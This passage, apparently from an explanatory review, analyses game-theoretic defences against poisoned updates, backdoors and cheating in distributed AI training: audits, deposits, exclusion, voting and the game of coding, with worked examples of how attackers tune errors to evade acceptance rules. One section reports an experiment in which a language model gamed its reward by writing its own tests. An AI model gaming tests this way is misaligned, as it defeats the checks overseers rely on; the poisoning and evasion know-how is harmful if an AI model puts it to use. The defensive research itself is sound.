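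By Das and colleagues' formula, the principal needs a budget of more than 25 audits to rule this out. Most of that capacity serves as a threat. The principal announces that it will use its whole budget to audit high claims if there are too many of them. Once people are honest, it carries out only about half the audits it could. A training server may also need inspection capacity that it rarely uses, so that participants can't escape inspection just because many others are cheating too.

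Das and colleagues also show how to use a fixed budget to minimise the largest gain anyone could make by lying. They recommend the filling method from the three-participant example, starting with the most profitable false claim. If the principal does not know how many people belong to each category, it can learn a good policy by trial and error. Its average shortfall per round relative to the best fixed policy in hindsight shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of rounds.

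In the simulations, the principal could audit less when penalties were larger, and never needed to audit the lowest claim. Tolerating lies was sometimes best. For example, when nearly everyone really belonged to the highest category, auditing all those honest claims to catch a few liars cost more than it saved.

The model fits exaggerated claims much better than poisoning because liars in it gain nothing beyond extra pay. The results also assume that audits never make mistakes and that the population is so large that no individual affects the totals. Das and colleagues leave small populations and unreliable audits to future work, but a consortium of ten hospitals would have both.

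### A proposal for training data

*Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation* (Kim, Choo and colleagues, 2026) proposes security games for AI training. It focuses mainly on people who supply poisoned data or dishonest feedback, such as paid annotators who rate a model's answers. An auditor with limited time commits to a randomized rule for rechecking ratings, and the attacker chooses which ratings to corrupt.

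A small amount of poison can be enough to change a model's behaviour. In some studies, about 250 poisoned examples affected models of any size, and in others, corrupting 1% to 5% of human preference ratings noticeably changed a model's answers. Nobody can recheck all the data closely enough to catch so little. Ordinary filters also arguably treat poisoning as a fixed pattern to recognise, which encourages attackers to design data that falls just below the filter's threshold. An auditor who plans for the attacker's response should be harder to evade.

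Attackers would rarely know the whole auditing rule, but they might learn which annotators or kinds of data the auditor tends to recheck. Kim, Choo and colleagues therefore defend the Stackelberg model as a cautious assumption, since a rule that works against a fully informed attacker should also work against one who knows less.

Kim, Choo and colleagues take their evidence that Stackelberg games work from physical security. The Federal Air Marshal Service, the US Coast Guard and the police at Los Angeles International Airport have all used these games to plan patrols, and the researchers credit the systems with saving the US government more than $100 million. This is good evidence that organisations can run randomised schedules in practice, but weaker evidence of deterrence, because savings don't measure how many attacks the patrols prevented. The proposal includes no experiment on training.

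Kim, Choo and colleagues concede that the payoffs would be hard to estimate. An airport can list its terminals and judge the harm from an attack on each. An auditor of training data would have to estimate how much each corrupted item changes the finished model, while the data keep changing and annotators may be working together. This is less of a problem for the attacker. Korzhyk and colleagues point out that the defender has to know the attacker's payoffs to compute the best plan, but the attacker needs to know only the coverage.

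In the three-participant example with a penalty of 80, the server has about 0.19 of an inspection to spare, which it can use to allow for errors in its estimates of the gains. If it gives every attack the same expected payoff, −6.9, coverage is 0.478 for A, 0.335 for B and 0.187 for C. But attacking A becomes profitable if the true gain is 73 instead of 60, an error of only 22%. Coverage of 0.51, 0.34 and 0.15 would keep all three attacks unprofitable even if every gain were 38% higher than estimated. This allocation is better if the server's errors tend to be larger for more valuable targets.

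### Attackers who scout the defences

A server that inspects updates after they arrive can keep secret whom it will inspect by waiting until then to select participants at random. Secrecy is harder when the protection must be in place beforehand, such as extra monitoring on a participant's machine, because an attacker can probe for it.

Even unreliable scouting can undermine deterrence. Suppose the server covers A with probability 0.478 and the penalty is 80, so an attack through A is unprofitable on average. Before attacking, the attacker gets a tip-off about whether the server is covering A this round, which is right 80% of the time. If the tip-off is that A is uncovered, the probability that the server is covering A falls to 19%, by Bayes' rule. An attack then has an expected payoff of 34, so the attacker waits for a round with such a tip-off.

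Ambreth, Kummari and Guizani (2026) include this kind of scouting in *Client-Level Defense Placement for Adversarially Robust Federated Reinforcement Learning*. In federated reinforcement learning, participants jointly train a policy (a rule for choosing actions) by trial and error, without sharing their raw experience. The defender has a budget for protecting some participants, and the protection works only with some probability. The attacker scouts imperfectly, updates their beliefs about who is protected, and attacks where the expected payoff is highest.

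The defender's problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case exactly in a reasonable time. For small systems, Ambreth and colleagues search all the feasible plans. For larger ones, they use random simulations to compare a limited set of candidate plans. Evaluating a plan also requires working out the attacker's best response. Their method for this step is guaranteed to find an attack at least half as rewarding to the attacker as the best one, so in the worst case the defender could be planning for an attack half as rewarding as the one it will face.

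In three simulated control tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and making two different robots run or walk, the method consistently outperformed choosing participants at random. It also outperformed two bandit methods, which learn from earlier rounds which choices have worked well. UCB favours options that could plausibly be the best, and Thompson sampling picks each option with the probability that it is the best. Bandit methods are a natural choice when the value of protecting each participant is unknown but stable, but past results are a poor guide when an attacker changes targets in response to the defence.

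The method also worked well when combined with two defences that filter updates at the server. Like the experiments on loss tests, these experiments used programmed attackers, so they measure protection and not deterrence.

### Suspicion and influence

Past behaviour can also guide inspections. *Repeated-Game Security for Restaking-Based Verifiable Inference* (2026) studies people who put down a deposit and earn money by running AI models for others. Each person is inspected more often when their suspicion score is higher, and the score fades to zero if they behave honestly. In a worked example, making inspections respond more strongly to suspicious signals cut the inspection rate for honest people from 37% to 14.5%. With the same deposit, no constant inspection rate would have been enough to deter cheating. In distributed training, though, this approach could add to the false alarms that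 honest participants with unusual data already face.

*Gaming and Cooperation in Federated Learning* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) suggests concentrating inspections on participants who have the most scope to manipulate the measures that determine their rewards. Its rule for spending an inspection budget is guaranteed to achieve at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible result in detecting these participants. However, an attacker who learned whom the rule tends to select could work through someone else.

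A recent experiment suggests that the choice of what to inspect can matter a great deal. In *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on programming problems, rewarding it when its answers passed an automatic test. The model had learned to cheat by writing its own test, and it did so in about a quarter of its answers at the start of the experiment. A check that required more resources could expose the cheating, but the budget covered only a third of the answers that passed.

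The training method compares each answer with others to the same problem, so a successful cheat gets the strongest reinforcement when most of the other answers fail. Li and colleagues therefore checked the problems with the fewest passing answers first. Cheating fell to nearly zero within about ten training steps in all three runs. When they checked problems in random order, with the same penalty and budget rule, 36% to 52% of answers were still cheats at the end. Targeted checking also took about half as many inspections, because the budget shrank as fewer answers passed.

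The size of the penalty also mattered. In the successful runs, an ordinary wrong answer scored halfway between a passing answer and a cheat that failed the expensive check. When Li and colleagues gave cheats the same score as wrong answers, targeted checks worked no better than random ones.

The cheat in this experiment was the model itself, and the penalties changed its behaviour directly through training, not through a decision about whether to break an announced rule. The experiment therefore did not test a Stackelberg game, but it does support focusing inspections where undetected cheating has the most influence. The best plan in the three-participant example gives more than half its coverage to A for the same reason.

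## Deposits, withheld pay and exclusion as penalties

In the three-participant example, doubling the penalty from 40 to 80 let a single inspection deter every attack. But a server can only impose penalties it can enforce. It can refuse to pay for an update, keep the participant's deposit, or ban the participant from later rounds.

This comparison uses the earlier values (B = 50, R = 10, C = 2) with an inspection rate of 0.2 and a detection rate of 0.8, and ignores false alarms. On top of the lost pay, the penalty must exceed 252.5 to deter someone who would otherwise work honestly, and 302.5 to deter someone who would join only to attack.

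### Withheld pay

The server can withhold pay as soon as an update fails inspection, without anyone else's agreement. An attacker who is caught loses the pay of 10 and has wasted work worth 2. That loss is too small to deter a participant who would otherwise work honestly, even if the server inspects every update. Deterrence would require catching more than 83% of attacks, and full inspection catches 80%.

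The server can put more at stake by paying only at the end of training and making culprits forfeit everything they have earned. After 26 accepted updates, a participant has 260 to lose, which is enough to deter an attack. Early attacks are still profitable, although a backdoor planted early may fade as honest training continues. Honest participants also have to work for a long time without income and trust a server that saves money whenever it accuses someone.

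### Deposits

A deposit puts a participant's money at risk from the first round. The participant hands over money or tokens before training starts and gets them back at the end unless the server judges one of their updates to be poisoned. On a blockchain, a smart contract usually holds the deposit, but someone still has to decide who sent poisoned updates. Blockchain developers call confiscating a deposit "slashing".

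A culprit cannot lose more than they have put in. If s is the chance of being caught, a deposit D deters an otherwise honest participant only if

B < s(R + D) / (1 − s)

With s = 0.16, a deposit of 252.5 deters attacks worth up to 50, and one of 1,000 deters attacks worth up to about 192. A backdoor in a bank's fraud detector could be worth far more. Larger deposits also exclude honest people who can't afford them.

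One solution is to let people deposit less if they accept more inspections. A deposit of 100 is enough at an inspection rate of just over 39%. If each inspection costs 1, admitting someone who deposits only 100 costs the server about 0.19 more per update.

Participants could also borrow money for a deposit, but that helps only if the borrowed money is at risk. *Network Security*, the documentation of a network that runs AI models for customers, says that people who back an operator with their own tokens cannot lose them. Their tokens therefore add nothing to the penalty, which comes only from the operator's own deposit.

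### Exclusion

A banned participant loses the profit from future rounds. Honest work earns v = R − C = 8 per round. Suppose participants value a payment one round later at β = 0.98 of its present value, because they would rather have the money sooner. If T rounds remain after the current one, a ban costs

V = v(β + β² + … + β^T) = vβ(1 − β^T) / (1 − β)

In a run with no end, this would be 8 × 0.98/0.02 = 392, more than enough to deter an attack without any deposit. But the value falls as the end approaches:

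| Rounds remaining | Value of future rounds | Deposit needed as well |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 340 | 0 |
| 50 | 249 | 3 |
| 20 | 130 | 122 |
| 5 | 38 | 215 |
| 0 | 0 | 252.5 |

A ban alone deters an attack only while at least 52 rounds remain. An attacker who needs just one poisoned update can work honestly for pay until the last round and then attack. In that round, attacking has an expected payoff of 48.4, compared with 8 for honest work. A ban alone therefore mostly delays such attacks.

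Hiding the end date, as Seddik and colleagues' defence requires, also helps here. If every round has a 1% chance of being the last, the value of future rounds stays at about 260, which is just enough. With a 2% chance, it is only 194. The run must therefore have about 100 rounds left on average, and participants must believe this.

Exclusion also does not deter someone who never wanted to stay. It is harsh after a single failed inspection, because at the earlier false alarm rate of 0.02, an honest participant would have a 55% chance of at least one false alarm in 200 rounds.

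### Letting participants vote

So far the server has decided who is guilty. In the scheme that Dong, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Defending Against Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning with Blockchain*, propose, other participants decide by vote. Each round has five steps:

1. A random draw picks some participants as proposers and others as voters. Everyone picked puts down a fixed deposit.
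2. The proposers train the model on their own data, and the blockchain provisionally averages their updates.
3. Each voter tests the combined model on private data, and accepts it if its score is at least 95% of the previous round's score.
4. If a majority accepts, the new model stands and the proposers share any deposits that earlier proposers have forfeited. Otherwise the network discards the update and all the proposers lose their deposits.
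5. Voters in the minority lose their deposits to voters in the majority.

Anyone who can no longer afford the deposit has to leave permanently.

The paper's theorem concerns dishonest votes. Suppose a fraction r of the voters are malicious and all vote dishonestly. If r is below half, each loses the deposit γ. If r is above half, they win the vote and each gains γ(1 − r)/r from the honest minority. Dong and colleagues average over all values of r from 0 to 1, treating them as equally likely, and get

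−½γ + (ln 2 − ½)γ ≈ −0.31γ

The average is negative, so they conclude that rational attackers will vote honestly. However, attackers who know they have a majority can expect to gain, and the formula omits any gain from getting a poisoned update accepted. The scheme also depends on the assumption that fewer than half of all participants are malicious. Even then, the voting panel must be large. If 20 of 50 participants are malicious, a random panel of five has a malicious majority 31% of the time.

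The deposits don't protect the vote itself. Someone who registers 51 identities in a network with 50 honest participants can control the verdicts, recover their own deposits and take those of honest voters. Voters also face the verifier's dilemma. Most rounds in the experiments ended in acceptance, so a voter who always accepted without checking would usually have been in the majority.

Dong and colleagues ran simulations with 50 participants, each starting with 64 tokens. In each round, five proposed and the other 45 voted. One task was predicting loan defaults, scored by accuracy. The other was recognising diseases in chest X-rays, scored on a scale where guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect model gets 1.

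| Task and share of attackers | Plain averaging | Voting and deposits | No attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans, 10% | 0.963 | 0.965 | 0.975 |
| Loans, 40% | 0.709 | 0.955 | 0.975 |
| X-rays, 10% | 0.677 | 0.683 | 0.695 |
| X-rays, 40% | 0.483 | 0.673 | 0.695 |

The scheme preserved most of the model's quality, and almost all the attackers eventually ran out of tokens. But as in Commey and colleagues' experiment, the attackers never responded to the penalties, so the results show that the scheme removes attackers, not that it deters them. The simulation also assumed, based on the theorem, that attackers would vote honestly. A separate simulation included dishonest voters, who lost all their tokens within about 40 rounds, but every proposer in it was honest. Neither simulation tested attackers who poison updates and then vote for them.

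The test has two other weaknesses. A backdoor that leaves ordinary accuracy unchanged passes the vote, and its proposers get their deposits back. Comparing each round with the previous one also allows gradual damage. Ten successive drops of 5% would take a score from 0.97 to 0.58 without any round failing the test, unless honest training repaired the damage in between.

#### Paying for someone else's attack

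Honest proposers lose their deposits if they share a rejected round with an attacker. With many attackers, larger deposits shortened the time honest proposers survived. *Adversarial procurement in blockchains* (2026) raises a similar concern that people who supply cryptographic proofs to a blockchain may be less willing to put down a deposit they could lose because of someone else's attack. The paper describes such collective penalties as practical if the deposits are small enough, but small deposits are also weak deterrents.

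#### Current deposit rules

FLock, a company that helped fund Dong and colleagues' research, offers a training system called FL Alliance with a design much like theirs. According to FLock's *Deep Dive*, both proposers and voters can gain or lose deposited tokens depending on the majority vote. FLock's *FL Nodes* adds that pay is proportional to the deposit. In its example, four participants with deposits of 50, 50, 100 and 100 tokens share 250 tokens per round for four rounds. Each reward is added to the participant's deposit, so if everyone is honest, a deposit of 50 grows to about 217. If a culprit can lose the whole balance, participants have the most to lose near the end of the run, when exclusion is the weakest deterrent.

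*MAGNET* (2026) describes another decentralised training network, with different levels of slashing. Its developers have tested the code, but not yet on a public network with adversarial participants.

### Banning attackers and admitting newcomers

If participants can recompute each other's work, a system can ban them without deposits or a vote on the model's quality. *Secure Distributed Training at Scale* (Gorbunov, Borzunov and colleagues, 2022; first released in 2021) uses this approach for training on public data. As in Zhao and colleagues' scheme, participants work from a fixed random seed and publish hashes before anyone knows whose work will be checked. A joint random draw then picks validators, who in the next step recompute other participants' updates instead of contributing their own.

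If a validator reports a mismatch, everyone else recomputes the disputed update. They ban the participant if the update was wrong and the validator if it was right, which discourages false accusations. Until the validators catch an attacker, a robust aggregation rule limits the damage.

Some violations, such as refusing to send data to one participant, are impossible to prove. In these cases, any participant may remove another by also leaving. Honest participants do this only to violators, so each pair that leaves includes at least one attacker. If seven of 16 participants are malicious and one of them removes an honest participant this way, the malicious share falls from 44% to 43%.

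Gorbunov and colleagues tested the scheme on an image classifier with those numbers. The seven attackers behaved honestly for 1,000 steps and then attacked at every step. With one validator per step, the chance that an honest validator checks a given attacker starts at about 9/16 × 1/16, or 3.5%. The group usually banned all seven within 150 steps. With strict limits on each update and two validators, which used an eighth of the computing power, the model recovered its accuracy after every type of attack tested. The scheme also worked with a small language model on 16 machines.

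Each participant has to run the whole model, which Dolatabadi and colleagues consider impractical for decentralised training with billions of parameters. Their later SENTINEL system also bans attackers.

#### The price of a new identity

A ban has little effect if a banned participant can return at once under another name. Gorbunov and colleagues therefore put newcomers on probation. Newcomers do the same work as everyone else, but the group uses their updates only to check their honesty. They must publish a hash at every step and pass a set number of random checks, and a single missing or wrong hash leads to a ban. There can be at most half as many newcomers on probation as trusted participants.

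Probation also makes it hard to run many identities on one computer. If someone splits their computing power evenly between two identities and each must pass ten checks, the expected number that become trusted is 2 × (1/2)¹⁰, or about 0.002, compared with one if all the power goes to a single honest identity.

Gorbunov and colleagues concede that attackers can always come back after another probation, so the ban only delays them and makes them work unpaid. With the illustrative values, each round of probation costs an attacker 10, made up of 2 for the work and 8 in lost profit. With the same discounting as before, probation must last at least 36 rounds for its total cost to exceed 252.5.

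Honest newcomers on probation would have to do work worth 72 for nothing. A deposit is often fairer, because honest participants get it back and a culprit who returns must put down a new one. Probation is better for volunteers who have computers but little money.

### Punishment through repetition

Participants can also punish a cheater by changing how they behave in later rounds. *Multi-round Master-Worker Computing* (Fernández Anta, Georgiou and colleagues, 2015) studies a server that sends the same task to n workers in every round. With probability q, the server verifies the answers, pays the honest workers and fines each cheater F times the number of cheaters caught, so three cheaters each pay 3F. Otherwise it accepts the majority answer and pays the workers who gave it.

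After each round, the server announces how many different answers it received. Workers begin honestly, but if there was more than one answer, they all send bogus results from then on. This makes the fines much larger, because everyone is cheating. Fernández Anta and colleagues prove that workers stay honest if both the pay R and the fine F exceed the cost of work C, and

C / (R + F⌈n/2⌉) < q < (R + C) / (2R + nF)

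where ⌈n/2⌉ is n/2 rounded up. With nine workers, R = 10, C = 2 and F = 3, the server must verify between 8% and 25.5% of rounds. At 10%, each honest worker earns 8 per round, but if everyone cheats, they each earn only 6.3 on average. The upper limit keeps the threat credible. If the server verified more often, a worker would do better to stay honest while everyone else cheated.

In simulations of a version with randomised behaviour, a bare majority of workers deviated at the start of a 200-round run. The scheme produced correct answers about as often as, or more often than, one based on reinforcement learning, and much more often than a mechanism that ignored past rounds. But the simulations assumed that deviating workers would comply after one round of punishment.

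Applying this to training would be difficult because the tasks must have one correct answer, which updates from private data don't have, and the workers must not know when the game will end. The game also leaves out malicious workers. A poisoner who wants to ruin the trained model would benefit if everyone else sent bogus work.

#### Paying when the server cannot check

Akbay and Zhang (2022), in *Distributed Learning with Strategic Users*, consider a server that cannot verify updates or impose fines. In each round, a participant either gives up some privacy by sending a useful update or sends random noise. The server can only decide whether to pay the participant, based on the current update and whether it paid them in the previous round.

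One of their payment rules uses these probabilities:

| | Useful update now | Noise now |
|---|---|---|
| **Server paid last round** | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| **Server did not pay last round** | 0.4 | 0.1 |

In the long run, a participant who always sends useful updates gets paid in two-thirds of rounds, and one who always sends noise gets paid in one-sixth. Each useful update therefore adds half a payment to the participant's expected pay, partly in the current round and partly through better chances of being paid later. If a payment is 10 and a useful update costs 2 to produce, sending one adds 5 in expected pay for a cost of 2, whatever the participant did before. This payment rule is a zero-determinant strategy, which lets one player in a repeated game fix a linear relationship between the players' average payoffs.

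The server doesn't know which updates are useful, so it estimates the true update m from the average of all the reports. It labels a report y as useful if

y · m > ½‖m‖²

which means that y points far enough in the same direction as m. The server then adjusts its payments for labelling errors. Suppose the labels are right 90% of the time. To pay useful updates with probability 0.8 and noise with probability 0.5, the server pays with probability 0.8375 when the label is "useful" and 0.4625 when it is "noise".

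Akbay and Zhang prove that training converges to within an error that shrinks as the number of participants grows and increases with the bias caused by labelling mistakes. In experiments with 50 participants, training converged against several fixed strategies, including tit-for-tat, though sometimes slowly. The participants did not adapt to the payments, so the experiments tested the training method more than the incentives.

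The scheme is designed to address laziness and privacy concerns, and Akbay and Zhang assume that no participants are malicious. A poisoned update that mostly agrees with the honest ones would earn the same pay. The labels may also become less reliable as training converges, because the true update shrinks towards zero.

### Harm found after training

A backdoor may go unnoticed until someone uses the finished model. If the server has already returned the deposits by then, it has nothing left to take, and a ban from a finished run does not penalize the attacker.

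The server can hold deposits for longer. XYO's *Staking Process* describes such a rule for a blockchain that is not used for training. Tokens stop earning rewards when their owner asks to withdraw them, but the network can still take them during a waiting period. FLock's published deposit rules for FL Alliance do not specify a waiting period after training.

Holding deposits for longer also means that they can be smaller. Let f be the chance that a poisoned update that passed inspection comes to light during the waiting period. The attacker keeps the pay and the outside benefit but loses the deposit. Deterring a participant who would otherwise work honestly in the last round then requires

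D > [(1 − s)B − sR] / [s + (1 − s)f]

With no waiting period, D must exceed 252.5, as before. If a hidden backdoor has a 5% chance of being discovered each month, a one-year wait gives f = 0.46 and lowers the required deposit to about 74. At an annual interest rate of 10%, locking up 74 for another year costs an honest participant 7.4, a little less than their profit from one round.

Confiscating deposits after a backdoor is found works only if the server can trace the backdoor to whoever planted it. The server must keep the individual updates, or signed hashes that participants can later match to the updates, for at least as long as it keeps the deposits. It also has to set the waiting period in advance, because participants who could withdraw their deposits early would do so before anyone found the backdoor.

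## Acceptance rules for attackers who need their updates accepted

To confiscate a deposit, the server must know who sent the poisoned update. Suppose it pays two participants to do the same calculation and their answers disagree. At least one answer is wrong, but the server can't tell which, because two differing answers don't give it a majority. The game of coding, which Akbari Nodehi and colleagues proposed for decentralised machine learning, lets the server use such answers without identifying who was wrong. If the two answers are close enough, the server accepts them and pays both participants. Otherwise, it discards both and pays nobody. An attacker who wants to cause a large error must therefore limit its size so that the server accepts the answers.

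The game of coding takes its name from coding theory, which studies how to recover data from redundant copies when some are corrupt. Repeating a calculation normally corrects errors only if honest copies outnumber bad ones. The game of coding drops the requirement of full correction and is used to work out how much error a rational attacker would choose to cause.

### Error and acceptance

Let u be the true answer, which for now is a single number. An honest participant reports u plus a random error, for example from rounding, of at most Δ in either direction. The attacker knows u and can report anything. The server announces a threshold η in advance. It accepts the two reports if they differ by at most ηΔ, and takes their midpoint as its estimate. The threshold must be at least 2, because two honest reports can differ by as much as 2Δ.

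Both players' payoffs depend on two quantities:

- The acceptance probability, PA, is the probability that the reports differ by at most ηΔ.
- The mean squared error, MSE, is the average of (estimate − u)² over the rounds that the server accepts.

The server wants a high PA and a low MSE. The attacker wants both to be high, because a rejected report earns no pay and has no influence on the result. The theory works for any payoffs with these properties. In the main example of Akbari Nodehi and colleagues, which sets Δ = 1, they are

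server = 25 × PA − MSE

attacker = log(MSE) + 0.75 × log(PA)

The server leads by publishing its threshold in a smart contract, and it uses the pessimistic convention for ties.

### Solving the game

The attacker can draw their error from any probability distribution, so they have infinitely many possible responses to the server's threshold. Akbari Nodehi and colleagues narrow these down by observing that, among responses with the same acceptance probability (PA), the attacker prefers the one with the largest error. For each threshold, the server therefore needs only a curve showing the largest possible MSE at each PA. This curve doesn't depend on either player's payoffs.

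They prove that the attacker can reach any point on the curve by adding or subtracting a fixed amount at random, or in some cases by mixing two such amounts. The table shows four points on the curve for a threshold of 4, assuming the honest error is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1.

| Attacker's error | PA | MSE | Attacker's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±3 | 1.00 | 2.3 | 0.85 |
| ±3.5 | 0.75 | 3.6 | 1.05 |
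| ±4 | 0.50 | 5.1 | 1.11 |
| ±4.5 | 0.25 | 6.9 | 0.89 |

An error of 3 always passes, because the honest report is never more than 4 away from it. An error of 4 passes only when the honest error happens to point in the same direction, which is half the time. The whole curve follows the formula

MSE = Δ² × [(η + 2)²/4 − 1.5(η + 2)PA + 7PA²/3]

which is exact for thresholds of 8/3 or more, and for lower thresholds unless PA is fairly close to 1. The attacker's best point for a threshold of 4 has a PA of 0.55 and an MSE of 4.7.

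The server repeats this calculation for other thresholds and picks the one with the highest payoff for itself:

| Threshold η | PA the attacker chooses | MSE | Server's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.37 | 2.1 | 7.1 |
| 4 | 0.55 | 4.7 | 9.1 |
| 6.75 | 0.81 | 10.1 | 10.1 |
| 8 | 0.92 | 13.2 | 9.9 |

The best threshold is about 6.75, because the server gains more from the extra usable rounds than it loses by tolerating more error. A threshold of 2 would accept every pair of honest reports and allow as little extra error as possible, but the attacker responds to it with reports that fail 63% of the time. Honest participants also benefit from the higher threshold, since they aren't paid for rejected rounds. With the earlier pay of 10 and cost of 2, they expect about 6.1 per round at a threshold of 6.75 and only 1.7 at a threshold of 2.

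The attack continues at this equilibrium. An MSE of 10.1 means the estimate is typically off by about 3.2, more than three times the largest honest error. However, the acceptance rule limits the harm. The midpoint is at most ηΔ/2 from the honest report, which is at most Δ from the truth, so no accepted estimate can be off by more than (η/2 + 1)Δ, or about 4.4 here. This bound holds even if the attacker is irrational.

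### How much the attacker wants acceptance

The outcome is very sensitive to the weight the attacker puts on acceptance, which is 0.75 in their payoff. The next table shows the game's solutions for a lower and a higher weight, with the server's payoff unchanged.

| Weight on acceptance | Best threshold | PA | MSE | Server's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2 | 0.15 | 3.2 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 6.75 | 0.81 | 10.1 | 10.1 |
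| 5 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 24.7 |

An attacker with a weight of 5 is almost harmless. They keep their error small enough to pass the strictest threshold every time, and the estimate is as accurate on average as a single honest report. An attacker with a weight of 0.25 prefers to cause an occasional large error, and the server gets a usable answer in only 15% of rounds.

With a weight of 1, the attacker's payoff is the logarithm of PA × MSE. This product is the average squared error the attacker causes per round, counting rejected rounds as zero, so a weight of 1 describes an attacker who receives no pay and wants to do as much total damage as possible. An attacker who also wants the pay should have a weight above 1, so a server can make attackers more cautious by paying more for accepted rounds. A weight below 1 describes an attacker with an unusual preference for rare, large errors, or one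 who also gains something when the server rejects a round.

### Many identities

One person can register many participants in an open network. Akbari Nodehi and colleagues study the extreme case of one honest participant and any number of attacking ones. The server accepts the reports if the highest and lowest differ by at most ηΔ, and again uses their midpoint. They prove that the best threshold and both players' equilibrium payoffs don't depend on how many identities the attacker has.

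Suppose the true value and the honest report are both 0, and the server accepts a spread of up to 4. An attacker with one identity can report 4, which moves the midpoint to 2. Eight more identities reporting 4 change neither the highest nor the lowest report, so the midpoint stays at 2. If the attacker used two identities to supply both extremes, such as 3 and −1, the midpoint would be only 1, because the honest report would lie between them.

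The server uses the midpoint of the reports because other ways of combining them would reward extra identities. For example, with nine attackers reporting 4 and one honest participant reporting 0, the mean is 3.6 and the median is 4. With an honest majority, however, the midpoint would be a poor choice because it depends only on the two most extreme reports.

Extra identities can still benefit an attacker despite the theorem. The attacker's payoff in the model depends only on PA and MSE, but a server that pays every participant would pay someone with ten identities ten times. Attackers would then have a good reason to register more identities, as they would to get around a ban. The extra pay might also make them more careful to stay within the threshold.

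Additional honest participants can make the server worse off. The server doesn't know how many there are, so it sets the threshold as if there were only one. An attacker who knows the number can adjust their error to it. Akbari Nodehi and colleagues describe one pair of payoff functions for which additional honest participants help the server and another for which they hurt it. They suggest checking for this problem before choosing a threshold.

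### What the attacker must not see

These results require at least one honest participant, whose error is symmetric and never exceeds a known Δ. The attacker must choose a report without seeing the honest one. The server must know the attacker's payoff function, which must increase with both the probability of acceptance (PA) and the mean squared error (MSE). *Game of Coding With an Unknown Adversary* (2025) and *Learning from Acceptance* (2026) instead study servers that have to learn how the attacker responds.

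The last condition is easy to violate on a blockchain, where anyone can read what others have submitted. At a threshold of 6.75, an attacker who had seen the honest report could submit one exactly 6.75 away, on whichever side did more damage. The server would always accept it, and the MSE would rise from 10.1 to 15.1. Participants should therefore post hashes of their reports before anyone reveals a number, as they do in the recomputation schemes.

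The early papers also assumed that the attacker draws errors from the same distribution whatever the true answer u is. Real attackers could adapt, for instance by adding more error when u is large. *Game of Coding under Computation-Dependent Adversarial Noise* (Akbari Nodehi and Maddah-Ali, 2026) proves that adapting doesn't help. The server's decision to accept depends only on the differences between reports, where u cancels out, and the estimate's error depends only on the participants' errors. If an attacker uses a different distribution for each value of u, averaging those distributions gives a single one with the same PA and MSE.

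This proof relies on the attacker caring only about the average size of the error. Someone planting a backdoor cares which calculations are wrong and in what direction. A strategy that scatters errors at random can have the same MSE as one that concentrates them where they help the backdoor, and the two then count as equally harmful in the game model.

### From numbers to updates

An update contains many numbers, so the server needs a rule for comparing vectors. In *Game of Coding for Vector-Valued Computations* (Akbari Nodehi, Moradi and colleagues, 2026), the server accepts two reports and averages them if the straight-line distance between them is at most ηΔ. The honest error is equally likely to be anywhere within a ball of radius Δ.

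The attacker now chooses the direction of its error as well as the length. Because the honest error has no preferred direction, PA and MSE depend only on the length of the attacker's error. The solution therefore works as before, by finding the largest MSE for each PA, letting the attacker pick a point, and choosing the best threshold. The attacker's optimal error has a random direction and either one fixed length or a mixture of two. The result covers updates of any size but only two participants, one honest and one attacking.

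Both participants must also compute the same thing. In federated learning, the server would have to count differences caused by participants' private data as honest error. Since the permitted error grows in proportion to Δ, the limit on harm might then be too loose to be useful. The method fits outsourced training on shared data much better.

### VISTA

Training takes thousands of rounds, and the best threshold changes during that time. *VISTA* (Akbari Nodehi, Mohajer and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for adjusting it. Participants compute the gradient, which gives the direction and size of the change that would improve the model. Early in training the gradient is usually large, so the model improves even if the server accepts some error. Near the end the gradient is small, and the same error could overwhelm it.

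Each round has four steps:

1. The server announces the current model and threshold, and the participants send back their gradients.
2. If any two gradients are more than ηΔ apart, the server discards them all and keeps both the model and the threshold as they are.
3. Otherwise, it estimates the gradient from the reports and updates the model. It also updates a running average of the gradients it has accepted, to estimate how large the next one will be.
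4. It sets the next threshold so that the attacker's best response will have an MSE of c times the squared length of that average, where c is a constant chosen in advance. The threshold can't go below 2 or above a set maximum.

With the attacker from the main example and c = 1, a gradient of length 3 gives a threshold of about 6.3, and one of length 2 gives about 3.5. Once the length falls below about 1.45, the threshold stays at 2. The server can't reduce the error further by being stricter, so it starts taking smaller steps, which lets errors from different rounds average out.

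#### The convergence result

The paper proves that the smallest expected squared gradient length in the first T rounds shrinks at least as fast as a constant times

ln T / √T

This matches the standard rate for stochastic gradient descent without attackers. Convergence for neural networks usually means that the gradient is close to zero, so small changes no longer improve the model.

The proof assumes that the server knows the true length of the gradient, whereas the practical version uses the running average. The proof also requires a minimum acceptance probability, and lowering that minimum weakens the guarantee proportionally. With a 1% minimum, the bound is 100 times as large as it would be if the server accepted every round.

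A more serious assumption is that the attacker's errors average to zero. Akbari Nodehi and colleagues justify this by assuming that the attacker considers only one round at a time, because earlier work had found symmetric errors to be optimal in a single round. But such an attacker has no reason to avoid always pushing in the same direction. Akbari Nodehi and colleagues had shown in the original paper that reversing the sign of the attacker's error changes neither PA nor MSE, so pushing in a constant direction has the same payoff as pushing at random.

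An attacker can bias training even when the server accepts every report. Suppose the model has a single parameter, the threshold is 2 and the attacker adds 1 to every report. The server always accepts, and its estimate of the gradient is too high by 0.5 on average. Training then settles where the true gradient is −0.5 instead of zero, and smaller steps don't help because the errors never cancel. An attacker who wanted to steer the model would choose this strategy. The paper leaves attackers who plan over several rounds to future work.

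#### The experiments

Akbari Nodehi and colleagues compared VISTA with a range of fixed thresholds on four tasks:

| Task | Parameters | Participants | Rounds | Attacker's weight on acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple function | 1 | 10, up to 9 attacking | 2,000 | 0.1 |
| Simple function | 3 | 2, 1 attacking | 10,000 | 0.03 |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 23,942 | 2, 1 attacking | 5,000 | 0.0003 |
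| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 11.2 million | 2, 1 attacking | 5,000 | 0.00001 |

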